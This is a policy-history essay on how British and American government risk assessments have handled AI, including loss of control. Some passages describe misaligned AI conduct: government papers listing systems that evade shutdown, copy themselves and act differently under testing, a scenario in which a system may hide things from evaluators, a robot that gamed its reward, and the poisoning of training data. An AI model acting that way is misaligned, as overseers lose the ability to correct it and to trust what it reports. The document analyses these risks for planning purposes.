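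One complaint was that the 2019 NSRA covered only the next two years. Hargreaves defended this by saying that officials can describe a risk in more detail over a short period and become less certain over a long one. Vallance told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." A programme at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, asked officials to assess the "velocity" of a risk, meaning how fast it can go from unlikely to likely, which matters a good deal for technology. A two-year assessment can miss slow risks because they fall outside the period, and it can miss fast ones if officials don't revise it often enough.

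The committee proposed a five-year assessment, reviewed every year and more often for fast-changing risks. It also proposed a 15-year assessment for chronic risks, unlikely risks and the most significant ones. If officials had adopted this when the report came out in December 2021, the shorter assessment would have run to December 2026 and the longer one to 2036.

Secrecy was the other main complaint. The members thought much of what they had read did not need to be secret. Nine expert groups checked parts of the assessment, but it was hard to find out who sat on them. The chair of the Natural Hazards Partnership, one of the nine, said some of its member agencies lacked the security clearance to review the whole process. Officials had good reasons to hide details of possible attacks, but those reasons hardly applied to floods or disease. Hargreaves himself said independent challenge was "probably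 our highest priority for the next round".

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning wanted a new independent body, the Office for Preparedness and Resilience, to audit the government's plans. It also asked officials to publish everything in the less secret version of the NSRA unless doing so would directly threaten national security. It recommended grouping risks by Ortwin Renn's classes, which the Blackett panel had described nearly ten years earlier.

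AI had only a small place in the committee's work. The committee took evidence on it as one of several case studies, and four witnesses stressed the value of international efforts to tackle its risks. But the report has separate boxes on climate change, space weather, biological security, Covid-19, a volcano and a damaged reservoir, and none on AI. In discussing international cooperation, the committee asked for global disease surveillance and gave high-security biological laboratories as an example of a danger that needs agreements between countries.

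The committee's most relevant finding for AI concerned the Office for Science and Technology Strategy, which the Prime Minister announced in June 2021 and which would scan the horizon for emerging technologies. Based on evidence from Vallance, who was to lead the office, the committee reported that there were no plans for this work to inform the NSRA. The gap between foresight and the register therefore remained after the pandemic, even in a unit the government had only just designed.

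### The engineers' review and the changes of 2022

In January 2021 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the first outside review of the NSRA. The Secretariat received the final report that September. The main recommendations, quoted by Hallett, were that officials should write a range of scenarios for each risk and that departments should work together to map how risks connect. The Academy called comprehensive thinking about connected risks "a key element that is missing from the current methodology".

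Their most radical advice was that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities, because officials can't estimate it with much confidence for every risk. Decisions should depend instead on how bad the event would be and how well the country could prevent it, respond to it and recover from it. Hallett, Letwin and two former chief scientific advisers agreed. This approach could help an unprecedented risk get priority, but officials would still need some way to choose among all the conceivable disasters.

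Officials took up parts of this advice in the 2022 NSRA:

- They replaced the flu scenario with a more generic pandemic, and broadened the one for emerging diseases.
- They began to judge accidents, disease and weather over five years instead of two, but kept two years for attacks.
- They added guidance that asks departments to consider which groups of people a risk would hurt most.

The new pandemic scenario changed less than its name suggests. The 2019 version assumed that 32.8 million people would fall ill and that 820,000 of them, or 2.5 per cent, would die. The published version of the new scenario keeps the same rates of illness and death, and its total is slightly higher only because the population is larger. Planners no longer assume that the virus is flu, which is an improvement, but they kept the flu numbers and still left out countermeasures, an approach that Hancock had criticised.

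The government made even less progress on connected risks. The Cabinet Office started a pilot scheme, but Hallett found no apparent reference to the subject in the 2022 NSRA and no evidence of progress in the government's update of December 2023.

The UK government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* answered the Lords partly by pointing to work already under way. The government later lengthened the assessment period, which partly met the committee's request. The 2023 public register followed the classified assessment much more closely than before, which largely answered the complaint about secrecy. But officials did not adopt Renn's classes, and the government never created the independent office.

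### What the government did after the inquiry

Hallett published her findings on 18 July 2024. She asked the government to stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and to assess a wider range of scenarios, along with prevention, combined effects, long-term risks, vulnerable people and the country's actual capabilities. She also wanted regular "red teams", groups that attack a plan to find its weak points, and an independent body with legal powers. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* records that she also wanted to abolish the lead department system for emergencies that affect the whole of society and put the Cabinet Office in charge of them.

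The UK government replied in January 2025 and reported on its progress that July in its *UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025). It kept the system of lead departments, arguing that the ministry with the expertise and contacts should do the planning, but made the Cabinet Office joint leader for the widest emergencies. It refused to set up a statutory body. Instead, expert panels with an outside chair would examine plans for one major risk at a time, starting in April 2026. The government promised to publish the panels' conclusions, except where security prevented it.

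The government promised to review its assessment method, and that review is now under way. The rolling updates to the NSRA, which the government says happen several times a year (UK government, 2025), partly address the concern about fast-moving risks. By July 2025 the government had set up five of eight planned expert groups to challenge the assessments and had begun work on a trial of red teams.

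The government had also begun to develop a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering to assess risks by their impact and the country's capability to respond to a broader range of scenarios. This is close to what the engineers had recommended nearly four years earlier, in September 2021. The delay suggests that changing the basic scoring takes years, even after more than 200,000 deaths and with the support of several chief scientific advisers.

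### How far the lesson applies to AI

The three reviews were about disease and civil emergencies in general, so applying them to advanced AI is an inference, and the differences are large. Officials could estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic from past ones, but they have no such record for loss of control of AI. Hallett's case that Covid-19 was foreseeable depends on SARS and MERS, two recent outbreaks of closely related viruses. Doctors also knew in outline how to respond to a new virus, by testing people, isolating the infected and developing a vaccine, whereas nobody has a tested response to an AI system that its operators can't shut down.

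A sceptic could therefore draw the opposite lesson from the pandemic. The government failed on a risk with good evidence and an agreed response, so it should fix its plans for known dangers before adding speculative ones. This is a reasonable argument about where to spend money, but a less convincing reason not to write a scenario, which costs little and can help planners find gaps in their knowledge.

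Some of the mistakes could easily happen again with AI. The pathogens committee said it couldn't estimate the impact of a new disease, and the department entered a small number anyway. Evidence about loss of control is at least as thin, so an official filling in the same form could also enter a small number. A scenario's author could repeat the contact tracing mistake by assuming that engineers will switch the AI system off within a day. The impact score would then be low, and nobody would plan for the case in which they can't.

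The rule about duplicates is also a problem, because officials let flu stand for all pandemics and could let a cyber attack stand for every emergency in which computers stop working. Much of the planning would carry over, since hospitals need backup power whatever caused the failure. But police looking for a criminal group, or diplomats putting pressure on a hostile state, wouldn't help much if an AI system were acting on its own. Someone would need the technical means and the legal authority to stop it.

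A volcanic eruption is a better precedent than Covid-19 for a danger with no entry in the register. The registers of 2008 and 2010 did not mention volcanoes. In April 2010, ash from Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland closed 300 airports in 12 European countries and disrupted seven million people's journeys. Sir John Beddington, chief scientific adviser at the time, told the Lords that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland", although they erupt often. Officials later added volcanic eruptions to the register. Eleven years after the ash cloud, the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning found that officials were still concentrating mainly on an eruption in Iceland.

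## 2023 to 2025: Britain lists AI as a chronic risk

The August 2023 edition of Britain's public risk register was the first to include AI, Tech Monitor reported. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, launched it 15 years after the first edition and eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tech Monitor also reported that critics accused ministers of not knowing how to respond to AI's dangers.

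### The AI text of 2023

The 2023 National Risk Register mentions AI in three places. In the foreword, Dowden named it as a technology that brings both opportunities and risks. A passage on chronic risks gives two examples of harm: AI could increase misinformation and disinformation or, "if handled improperly, reduce economic competitiveness". A short box on AI gives no examples of harm. It mentions "a range of potential risks" and then lists what the government was doing: a taskforce, a global summit on AI safety, the National AI Strategy of 2021, and a "central risk function" that would identify and monitor risks from AI.

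That is a very short list of harms. Disinformation is the only one that AI would cause directly, since losing competitiveness is mostly a danger of using AI badly or too little. Officials did not mention AI-assisted cyber attacks or weapons, accidents, lost jobs or loss of control.

This is partly because officials finished the classified assessment behind the register in autumn 2022, around when ChatGPT came out, so they had settled the scores before most of the public argument about AI began. They probably added the AI box late. They introduced it, along with boxes on climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime, as a chronic risk "previously found in the NRR". That description is wrong if Tech Monitor was correct that AI was new to the register.

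AI has no dot on the 2023 grid because no chronic risk has one. Officials had removed chronic risks from the classified NSRA in 2022, and the public register followed. They wanted a document that emergency planners could use, and they argued that governments deal with chronic risks by changing policy rather than by mounting an emergency response. They promised a separate process for assessing chronic risks.

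But in the same passage officials described the implications of AI as "spanning chronic and acute risks". By their own account, part of the subject belonged on the grid, yet none of the 89 entries is an AI event. The closest entries are failures with other causes. Officials put the chance of a technological failure in critical financial market infrastructure at more than 25 per cent over five years, and the chance of losing all fixed and mobile communications at once at 1 to 5 per cent. They rated both impacts as moderate.

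The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) put this gap first in a list of ten suggested improvements. The Centre, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, welcomed the central risk function but wanted AI included among the acute risks because AI could worsen accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation. It also asked the government to name the department or team responsible for each listed risk, and to include extreme risks in the promised assessment of chronic risks, looking 15 to 25 years ahead.

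Its examples are weaker than its general point. Officials can account for AI-assisted cyber attacks by raising the score of an existing entry. An accident that only an advanced AI system could cause would have been harder to account for that way.

### The papers for the Bletchley summit

The government issued several discussion papers for the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The papers went much further than the register had three months earlier. In presenting the main paper, the UK Government (2023) highlighted misuse, social harms and loss of control. It also attached a notice that the paper did not represent government policy.

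The UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* described two ways that people might lose control of AI. They might gradually hand over control to misaligned systems, meaning systems whose goals differ from what people intended, or future systems might actively reduce human control. In its introduction, the paper acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated, and it concluded only that more research was necessary.

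Two annexes looked at the risks in more detail, over very different periods.

#### Generative AI to 2025

The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, which draws partly on intelligence assessments, covers only the key risks over about 18 months and excludes all military uses. It gives three reasons for the short period: the technology was moving fast, experts disagreed about how to measure it, and it could do so many things that its effects were hard to assess.

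Within those limits, they judged generative AI more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones, though it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. They ranked digital risks such as hacking and fraud as the most likely and the most harmful. They expected political risks, such as mass deception, to become as significant as digital ones by 2025, and physical risks to rise as companies built AI into infrastructure. AI could help terrorists gather knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but terrorists would still need materials and equipment.

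The paper called it "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. On its published probability scale, "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 per cent chance, and the register gives any chance above 25 per cent its top likelihood score of 5. Anyone who took the scale literally would therefore have started planning for automated hacking, even though the word "unlikely" sounds reassuring.

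*Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, written in 2023, never names loss of control. It defines a threat as a risk that involves "an actor with intent", and much of its analysis is organised around criminals, terrorists and other groups who might use AI. It comes closest to loss of control in saying that unanticipated risks will "almost certainly" emerge, including some caused by the unpredictability of AI systems. It also warns that inappropriate use by a large organisation could set off cascading failures. The omission was fair for a paper about the next 18 months, but it shows how a short period and a focus on attackers can exclude a risk before anyone has judged how serious it is.

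#### Future risks of frontier AI

*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), by the UK government's chief scientific adviser's office, covers the period to 2030 and briefly looks beyond it. The government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. The office consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. Their estimates of when AI might match people across most mental tasks ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some said it never would.

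*Future Risks of Frontier AI* sorts risks into eight categories. One is loss of human control and oversight, after which an autonomous model takes harmful actions. Others include misuse by malicious people, unintended outcomes when AI systems interact, and reliance on AI that people can't later undo.

They also considered whether AI could threaten human existence. Their answer was that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future systems that were misaligned or badly controlled, although many experts thought it very unlikely. They then worked through what would have to happen. An AI system would need some control over something consequential, such as weapons or the financial system. It would also have to defeat people's attempts to stop it. The authors described three routes to that point:

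- A highly autonomous system that can improve itself pursues its goals in a way that harms people, and avoids correction or being switched off.
- One company gets so far ahead that its model underlies several key systems, which then fail together in unexpected ways.
- People hand more and more control of critical systems to AI that they don't fully understand, until they can't take it back.

The paper lists capabilities that would make these outcomes more likely, including an AI system's ability to act autonomously, cooperate with other AI systems, copy itself between computers to evade shutdown, behave differently when tested, and improve itself. Experts disagreed about whether anyone could build a reliable way to switch such systems off, and they had no agreed way to measure these capabilities.

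The science office's paper contains much of what a risk owner needs to write a register scenario for loss of control: a cause, a sequence of events and a list of warning signs. But it gives no probability, and its main conclusion is only that the threat can't be ruled out. The older entry test required an official to show that an accident reached a minimum likelihood. An official could therefore accept the paper's findings and still leave loss of control off the register.

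The attention to human extinction probably didn't help. A runaway AI agent that disrupted payments for a week wouldn't threaten anyone's survival, but it is surely more likely than one that would. The paper gave that sort of event one line in its list of categories and part of one scenario. It also argued that fixing today's harms is good preparation for some later ones, and that neglecting clear near-term risks in favour of unpredictable future ones would be inefficient. That is a reasonable view for a department with a limited budget, but it also gave officials a reason to put off the harder scenario.

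### The first AI 2030 scenarios

The Government Office for Science also wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030. It started from 27 uncertain factors and grouped them under five headings: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can get access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It then set two extreme outcomes for each heading, which gave 32 possible combinations.

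The team then checked every outcome against the others and discarded combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Experts thought, for example, that very capable AI would tend to coincide with tightly controlled access, weaker safety and less international cooperation. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the final five. More than 70 people from industry, universities and government contributed to the work.

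The scores below run from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score for access means many people can obtain and adapt the most advanced models.

| Heading | Unpredictable Advanced AI | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
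| Global cooperation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two of the five stories involve something like loss of control. In one, open-source developers release autonomous agents that pursue their goals regardless of side effects and sometimes hijack other people's data and computing power. In the other, "Knife's Edge", a company launches a system that may be able to improve itself. Its evaluators can't tell whether the system detects that it is being tested and hides something as a result.

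That second story still scores 4 out of 5 for safety. The score seems to reflect how much safety work the companies have done rather than how much danger remains, so a reader who looked only at the numbers would misjudge the danger.

The science office put the most extreme outcome, an AI system that improves itself until it exceeds all humans at every mental task, among its "wildcards", events it considered possible but not likely by 2030. It suggested that policymakers use these wildcards to test their plans, whereas risk registers are supposed to exclude such extremes. But the science office did leave all new British government action out of its scenarios, much as health officials left countermeasures out of the pandemic scenario, so that readers could test possible policies against them.

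#### The delay

In October 2023 the UK Government published short versions of the five stories and promised the full report "shortly". The full report has January 2024 on its cover but came out 15 months later, on 28 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report*.

Outside readers therefore already had the outlines, but they had to wait until April 2025 for the scores, the evidence, the wildcards and the advice on using the scenarios to test a plan. The Government Office for Science had suggested that the report might help businesses and local authorities. The report warned that parts of it might soon become dated, and its account of the technology, which stopped in 2023, clearly was by the time they could read it. It described agents as able to manage only "relatively basic tasks", and one of its main examples of an autonomous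 agent was AutoGPT, which users said often got stuck in a loop.

Officials may have worked from the full version of the scenarios before the public could read it. When the Government Office for Science replaced the scenarios with new ones in 2026, it wrote that departments had used the first set widely. It didn't say when they started, so this early use is only an inference. There is also no published sign that a department used any of the scenarios to propose a risk for the NSRA.

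### The 2025 register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) appeared on 16 January 2025 and was the first edition to draw on the rolling version of the NSRA. It contained 89 risks in nine themes, as many as in 2023, according to the BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). Officials kept AI in the same category as before. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, later confirmed in an answer to Parliament that they had referred to it "as a chronic risk" (Jarvis, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

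The unchanged status matters more in 2025 than in 2023. Officials had finished the earlier scores around the time of ChatGPT's release, so they could fairly say the assessment came too soon to cover what followed. By January 2025 the government had hosted a summit on AI safety and published a paper that included loss of control among its eight categories of risk. The government also wrote in the new foreword that officials could now update risks as often as better evidence or changes in the world required.

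Some of the delay may still have been due to the order in which risks were updated, because the 2025 edition included only the first batch of updates under the new system.

The foreword also mentions the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from a trusted security software supplier crashed computers around the world. The government took it as evidence that a technology failure can disrupt services people depend on every day. Officials now had a recent example of a sudden, accidental and widespread software emergency, which they would have lacked if they had tried to write an AI accident scenario in 2017.

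### The AI chapter of the Chronic Risks Analysis

On 8 July 2025, the UK government published the separate assessment of chronic risks it had promised in 2023, describing it as its first risk assessment designed for the medium to long term. For nearly two years before that, the government had classed AI as a chronic risk without publishing an assessment of such risks.

In its four-page chapter on AI, the UK government concentrated on frontier AI and named three drivers: advances in machine learning, more computing power and huge sets of training data. It said these had allowed a few large companies to dominate the market. It also said the computing power used to train AI models was doubling every three to four months, a figure from a 2023 review.

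The harms are much more varied than in the 2023 register:

- AI systems can make biased decisions, and attackers can corrupt the data that developers train them on.
- Criminals and hostile groups can use AI for disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks and child sexual abuse material.
- Automation can disrupt whole industries and reduce income tax receipts.
- Unequal access can widen global inequality, and wider use of AI can increase energy consumption.

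A diagram connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic, including organised crime and the dominance of global technology companies. The other two, cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, are acute and have entries in the register. The note beside CBRN attacks reads "Frontier AI may be used to design bioweapons". This is the closest the chapter comes to describing a catastrophe, and it gives no estimate of how many people such a weapon might kill.

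They also gave no dates. They divided the future into "short-term trajectories", such as growing mistrust and easier access to AI for unsophisticated criminals, and "longer-term uncertainties", such as the number of jobs lost and an AI arms race between countries. Elsewhere they advised organisations to imagine how a combination of risks might develop over periods from one year to 20 years and beyond, but they didn't apply those periods to AI.

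The entry doesn't mention loss of control. The closest phrase is in the definition, which states that rapid advances could mean AI "outpacing safety measures" but not what might happen then. Neither the vulnerabilities nor the possible futures include an uncontrolled system.

The omission is hard to attribute to ignorance, because the Government Office for Science had written the 2023 paper on frontier AI and produced the analysis jointly with the Cabinet Office. The AI chapter cites that paper, but only to support a sentence about AI creating content, passing exams and making pictures. It doesn't use the category about control, one of the paper's eight categories of future risk. The government has given no reason. It may have thought the risk too speculative, or too sudden for a document about slow problems. If the second guess is right, neither document covered the risk because the government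 had classed AI as chronic in the register and then left emergencies out of the chronic risks analysis.

The evidence was also rather old. Eight of the chapter's 14 footnotes cite work from 2023 or earlier, and the other six cite the government's own strategies, guidance and announcements. The chapter's examples of action to reduce the risk were an AI laboratory in the health service, a new laboratory for AI security research, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. The chapter didn't mention the central risk function that officials had presented in 2023 as the way to identify and monitor risks from AI.

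### What the chronic label changes

Unlike an entry in the register, the AI chapter has no likelihood score, no place on the grid, no reasonable worst-case scenario and no list of capabilities responders would need. It doesn't name a lead department, and its examples of mitigation come with a warning that they may not represent current policy.

Officials also revise the chronic analysis far less often than the rolling NSRA, even though AI is one of the fastest-changing subjects on either list. The UK government described the analysis as a "snapshot in time" and planned the next one before the end of the current Parliament, which could mean 2029.

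#### The case for it

The best argument for calling AI a chronic risk is that it changes many risks at once. A single entry would have to describe one event, and any event officials chose would misrepresent the rest. The diagram of seven connections gives planners a better picture of AI than one dot would.

The method can also find combinations of risks that a list of single emergencies would miss. The UK government's guidance for organisations gives a worked example in which AI-designed ransomware makes cyber attacks more frequent and severe, companies all try to hire defenders at the same time, and a shortage of skilled people leaves many of them exposed.

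Most of the remedies also fit the "chronic risk" label. Governments deal with biased decisions, market power and lost jobs through regulation, competition law and training, and local emergency planners can't do much about any of them.

Declining to score a risk can also be more honest. By not scoring AI, officials at least avoided giving it a misleadingly low score, like the one the health department gave emerging diseases before Covid-19.

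#### The case against it

With AI labelled a chronic risk, neither list has an entry for a sudden emergency that an AI system causes on its own. The misuse of AI does have acute counterparts, in the entries for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological attacks. Officials can list a chronic risk and related acute risks separately. Climate change is a chronic risk, for example, but the floods, heatwaves and wildfires it worsens have their own entries. Likewise, antimicrobial resistance is listed as a chronic risk and a pandemic as an acute one.

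Even for misuse, the existing entries may not show how AI changes the risk. In 2023 the UK government put the chance of a cyber attack on infrastructure at 5 to 25 per cent over two years, a likelihood score of 4. If AI raised the true figure from 6 to 24 per cent, an attack would be four times as likely, but the score would stay the same. The department responsible might know about the change, but a hospital or council with only the public register would not.

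Ministers' replies suggest that classing AI as a chronic risk can also leave questions about specific emergencies unanswered. In February 2026 somebody asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis said that officials kept all risks under review, and that AI was already on the list of chronic risks and in the chronic risks analysis. The analysis's chapter on AI doesn't mention loss of control.

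Something similar had happened a few months earlier, when Jarvis received a question about climate tipping points, at which a slow change becomes a fast one. Jarvis (2025) replied in *Climate Change* that the register covers discrete events "likely to occur over the next two-five years". If officials applied that test, they would have to remove most of the register's risks, including a pandemic, because they consider nearly all of them fairly unlikely. The register requires an event to be plausible and serious, and a sudden AI emergency could meet that standard without being likely.

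MPs have also complained that they can't see how the government manages the risks on the chronic list. In an April 2026 letter, Berry, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked ministers to give Parliament and the public the analysis behind their management of four chronic technology risks: AI, reliance on digital platforms, the dominance of global technology companies, and end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. The government had published no chapter on encryption and said its analysis was under review.

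By then, others were treating AI as a possible emergency. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a report on Britain's preparedness for AI security incidents. According to a summary by the lawyer Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the report warned of a growing risk of major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure or misuse by malicious people.

Three weeks later Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, included AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" in his annual speech on threats. He described them as potential future risks and said he wasn't forecasting Hollywood scenarios. The House of Lords Library, which quotes the speech in a briefing, adds that nobody knows how likely or serious the risk is.

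In a speech three months after the chronic risks analysis, McCallum named the danger that its AI chapter had left out. The security service and the AI Security Institute can study a danger whether or not the register lists it. But neither runs hospitals, power stations or local emergency planning, and the people who do still had no published scenario to plan for.

The 2025 NSRA may have contained an acute AI scenario that only cleared officials and local planners could see. Jarvis mentioned only the chronic risk in his answer, which is weak evidence against this, since he could have said that officials were assessing acute scenarios without revealing anything about them.

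## 2022 to 2026: the United States orders an assessment of AI catastrophe

British officials chose to put AI on their list of chronic risks, while the US Congress required the government by law to assess the most extreme risks, including those from new technology. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. A version of it became law that December as part of the annual defence bill.

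### What Congress asked for

The Act assigned the assessment to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They had to coordinate with more than a dozen other parts of government, including the Pentagon and NASA.

The U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Congress gave six examples of such threats: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies.

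The list doesn't name AI, but the last item clearly covers it. The word "accidental" matters most, because it includes disasters that nobody intended. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs took a narrower view. Its report on the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) named AI as a possible emerging risk, but only if people abused it.

The first report to Congress was due by 23 December 2023, with another every ten years. It had to include expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, giving likelihood and consequences separately. For individual threats, Congress wanted estimates only where they were "reasonably feasible and credible". It also asked for a forecast of how the risk would change over ten years, and for a full list of threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood".

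These terms are close to the opposite of Britain's entry rules, which exclude highly unlikely extremes and look only two to five years ahead.

### RAND's comparison of six hazards

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from a research centre that the think tank RAND runs for it. RAND announced the result in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress.

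*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) takes "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covers synthetic biology under pandemics. It reviews published, unclassified research to assess how each hazard could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, how good the evidence is, and what could be done about it.

RAND's assessment rates consequences in four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of the economy and government, and reduced "human capability", which includes people's health and their control over their surroundings. The lowest band for deaths is "millions or fewer" and the highest is "billions or more". Even the British pandemic scenario, which gets Britain's top impact score, would fall into the lowest band.

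They gave a numerical likelihood only for some hazards.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Trend over ten years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Constant | Clear geological record, with gaps |
| Asteroid or comet | About 3 km wide: once in 10 million years; about 30 m wide: once a century | Constant or falling | Past craters and observed orbits |
| Climate change | Under 1 per cent for warming of more than 4°C | Rising | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
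| Pandemic | Natural ones becoming more likely; engineered ones hard to assess | Rising | Strong for natural ones, little for engineered ones |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 per cent | Rising | Direct effects well understood |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | Uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not basing the whole comparison on probabilities. First, there was too little evidence for several of the hazards, and the researchers thought even a structured survey of experts would be inadequate for very new risks. Second, the hazards come from such different processes that a single number for each would hide more than it revealed.

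They relied instead on storylines, which are step-by-step descriptions of how a disaster could unfold. A storyline shows which steps are well understood and where somebody could intervene. They also warned that low confidence in an estimate doesn't mean the event is improbable. This usefully corrects the older British practice, in which officials set aside risks because they couldn't assess them.

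However, Congress had asked for a combined estimate over 30 years, with no exception for poor evidence, and RAND didn't provide one. The omission is understandable because a made-up figure for AI could have misled planners as badly as Britain's figure for emerging diseases did before Covid-19. But a wide range with the disagreements explained would have come closer to what the law required.

### Why AI was harder to score than a volcano

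Geologists have identified at least 47 supereruptions, the largest class of volcanic eruption. Researchers use that record to estimate the chance of another at 6.7 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.2 per cent over 30 years. A supereruption would therefore pass the older British entry test of 1 in 100,000 a year and get the lowest likelihood score. The chance of an impact by an asteroid 3 km wide is about 100 times too low to pass. Astronomers can also find individual asteroids and calculate their paths.

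AI has no comparable record, because there was no past AI catastrophe to measure, whereas volcanologists could measure ash deposits from real eruptions. RAND's search of its main academic database returned 88 results on AI risk and only 16 on supervolcanoes, so the problem wasn't a shortage of papers.

AI also has no physical effect of its own, unlike an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption. Willis and colleagues treated it mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. To estimate the chance that AI causes a nuclear war, for example, an analyst would first need a credible estimate of the chance of nuclear war without AI, and none exists. The answer would also depend on how carefully companies build AI systems, how governments regulate them and who uses them.

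The probability of nuclear war is about as uncertain as that of an AI catastrophe, but RAND could describe the consequences of nuclear war in detail because scientists know what nuclear weapons do. Researchers disagreed about what an AI catastrophe would even look like, which made its severity hard to assess as well as its likelihood.

### What RAND concluded about AI

Willis and colleagues wrote that AI could add to catastrophic risk if malicious people used it or if it influenced critical systems in unintended ways. To show how unintended influence can start, they described a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball, rewarding it when a human observer thought it had succeeded. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grab. They also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in one day in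 2012 because of a fault in new trading software.

They then worked through the other hazards:

- **Nuclear war.** A badly designed AI system could set off a weapon by itself, but they thought it much likelier that AI would contribute to a human mistake, for example by wrongly reporting an enemy strike.
- **Pandemics.** AI could help somebody design a dangerous pathogen, although making it would still take equipment and practical skill.
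- **Infrastructure.** Attackers could corrupt the data used to train an AI system that guards a power grid, so that it misses their attack.

They thought existing AI could already cause this kind of trouble, but found "inadequate evidence" that it would lead to a global catastrophe within the period they considered.

They were more dismissive of an AI takeover. They saw "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur" over 30 years, called its likelihood over 100 years unknowable, and described the idea as a thought exercise in philosophical circles. They also asked what a highly capable system would have to do to cause a global catastrophe, even after people had lost control of it. This is a fair question, and the British science office had tried to answer it a year earlier with its three routes to loss of control.

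The 30-year judgement has weak support. Its footnote cites two works, one about AI consciousness and the other about whether language models' new abilities really appear suddenly. Neither bears directly on whether people could lose control of an AI system, and such a system wouldn't need to be conscious to do harm.

The same chapter also reports surveys that are hard to reconcile with its conclusion of "no compelling evidence". In 2022 the median answer from 559 machine learning researchers was a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 per cent. These are opinions, and RAND was right not to adopt them as its own estimate. But "nobody knows" would have been a safer conclusion, because a busy official could easily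 read "no compelling evidence" to mean that a catastrophe won't happen.

RAND was also unclear about the trend. In one table it listed the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, but in the text it wrote that the uncertainties were too large to determine the change with any confidence. Its database searches ended on 11 September 2023, six months after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the assessment came before most of the research on AI agents.

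Benjamin Boudreaux, one of RAND's researchers on the assessment, worried more about gradual harm. At an event reported in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), he said AI might be a "slow-moving catastrophe", like climate change. His description sounds much like Britain's chronic label, but the American assessment covered slow and sudden harms in one document, including the gradual erosion of institutions, a false nuclear alarm and a takeover.

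### The duties that came after the assessment

Congress wanted the assessment to lead to a plan, an exercise to test the plan, and a report on how it went.

| Duty | Deadline | Public result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks and report to Congress | 23 December 2023, then every ten years | RAND's assessment, October 2024 |
| Add a strategy for catastrophes to each federal interagency emergency plan | None | None known |
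| Run a national exercise to test the strategy | One year after the strategy is added | None known |
| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | One year after the exercise | None known |

No results are public, but officials may still have done some of the work. The law doesn't require them to publish the strategy, so the department may have written one for internal use. A national exercise would be harder to hold without anyone noticing.

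The deadlines were badly designed. The strategy has no deadline, and every later deadline depends on when the strategy is finished. If the department never finishes it, the exercise and the final report never become due.

The strategy would suit an AI emergency well. The U.S. Code requires it to assume that several kinds of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces can't help much. It must then set out how to meet people's basic needs, which doesn't require knowing whether an AI system, a solar storm or a war caused the failures.

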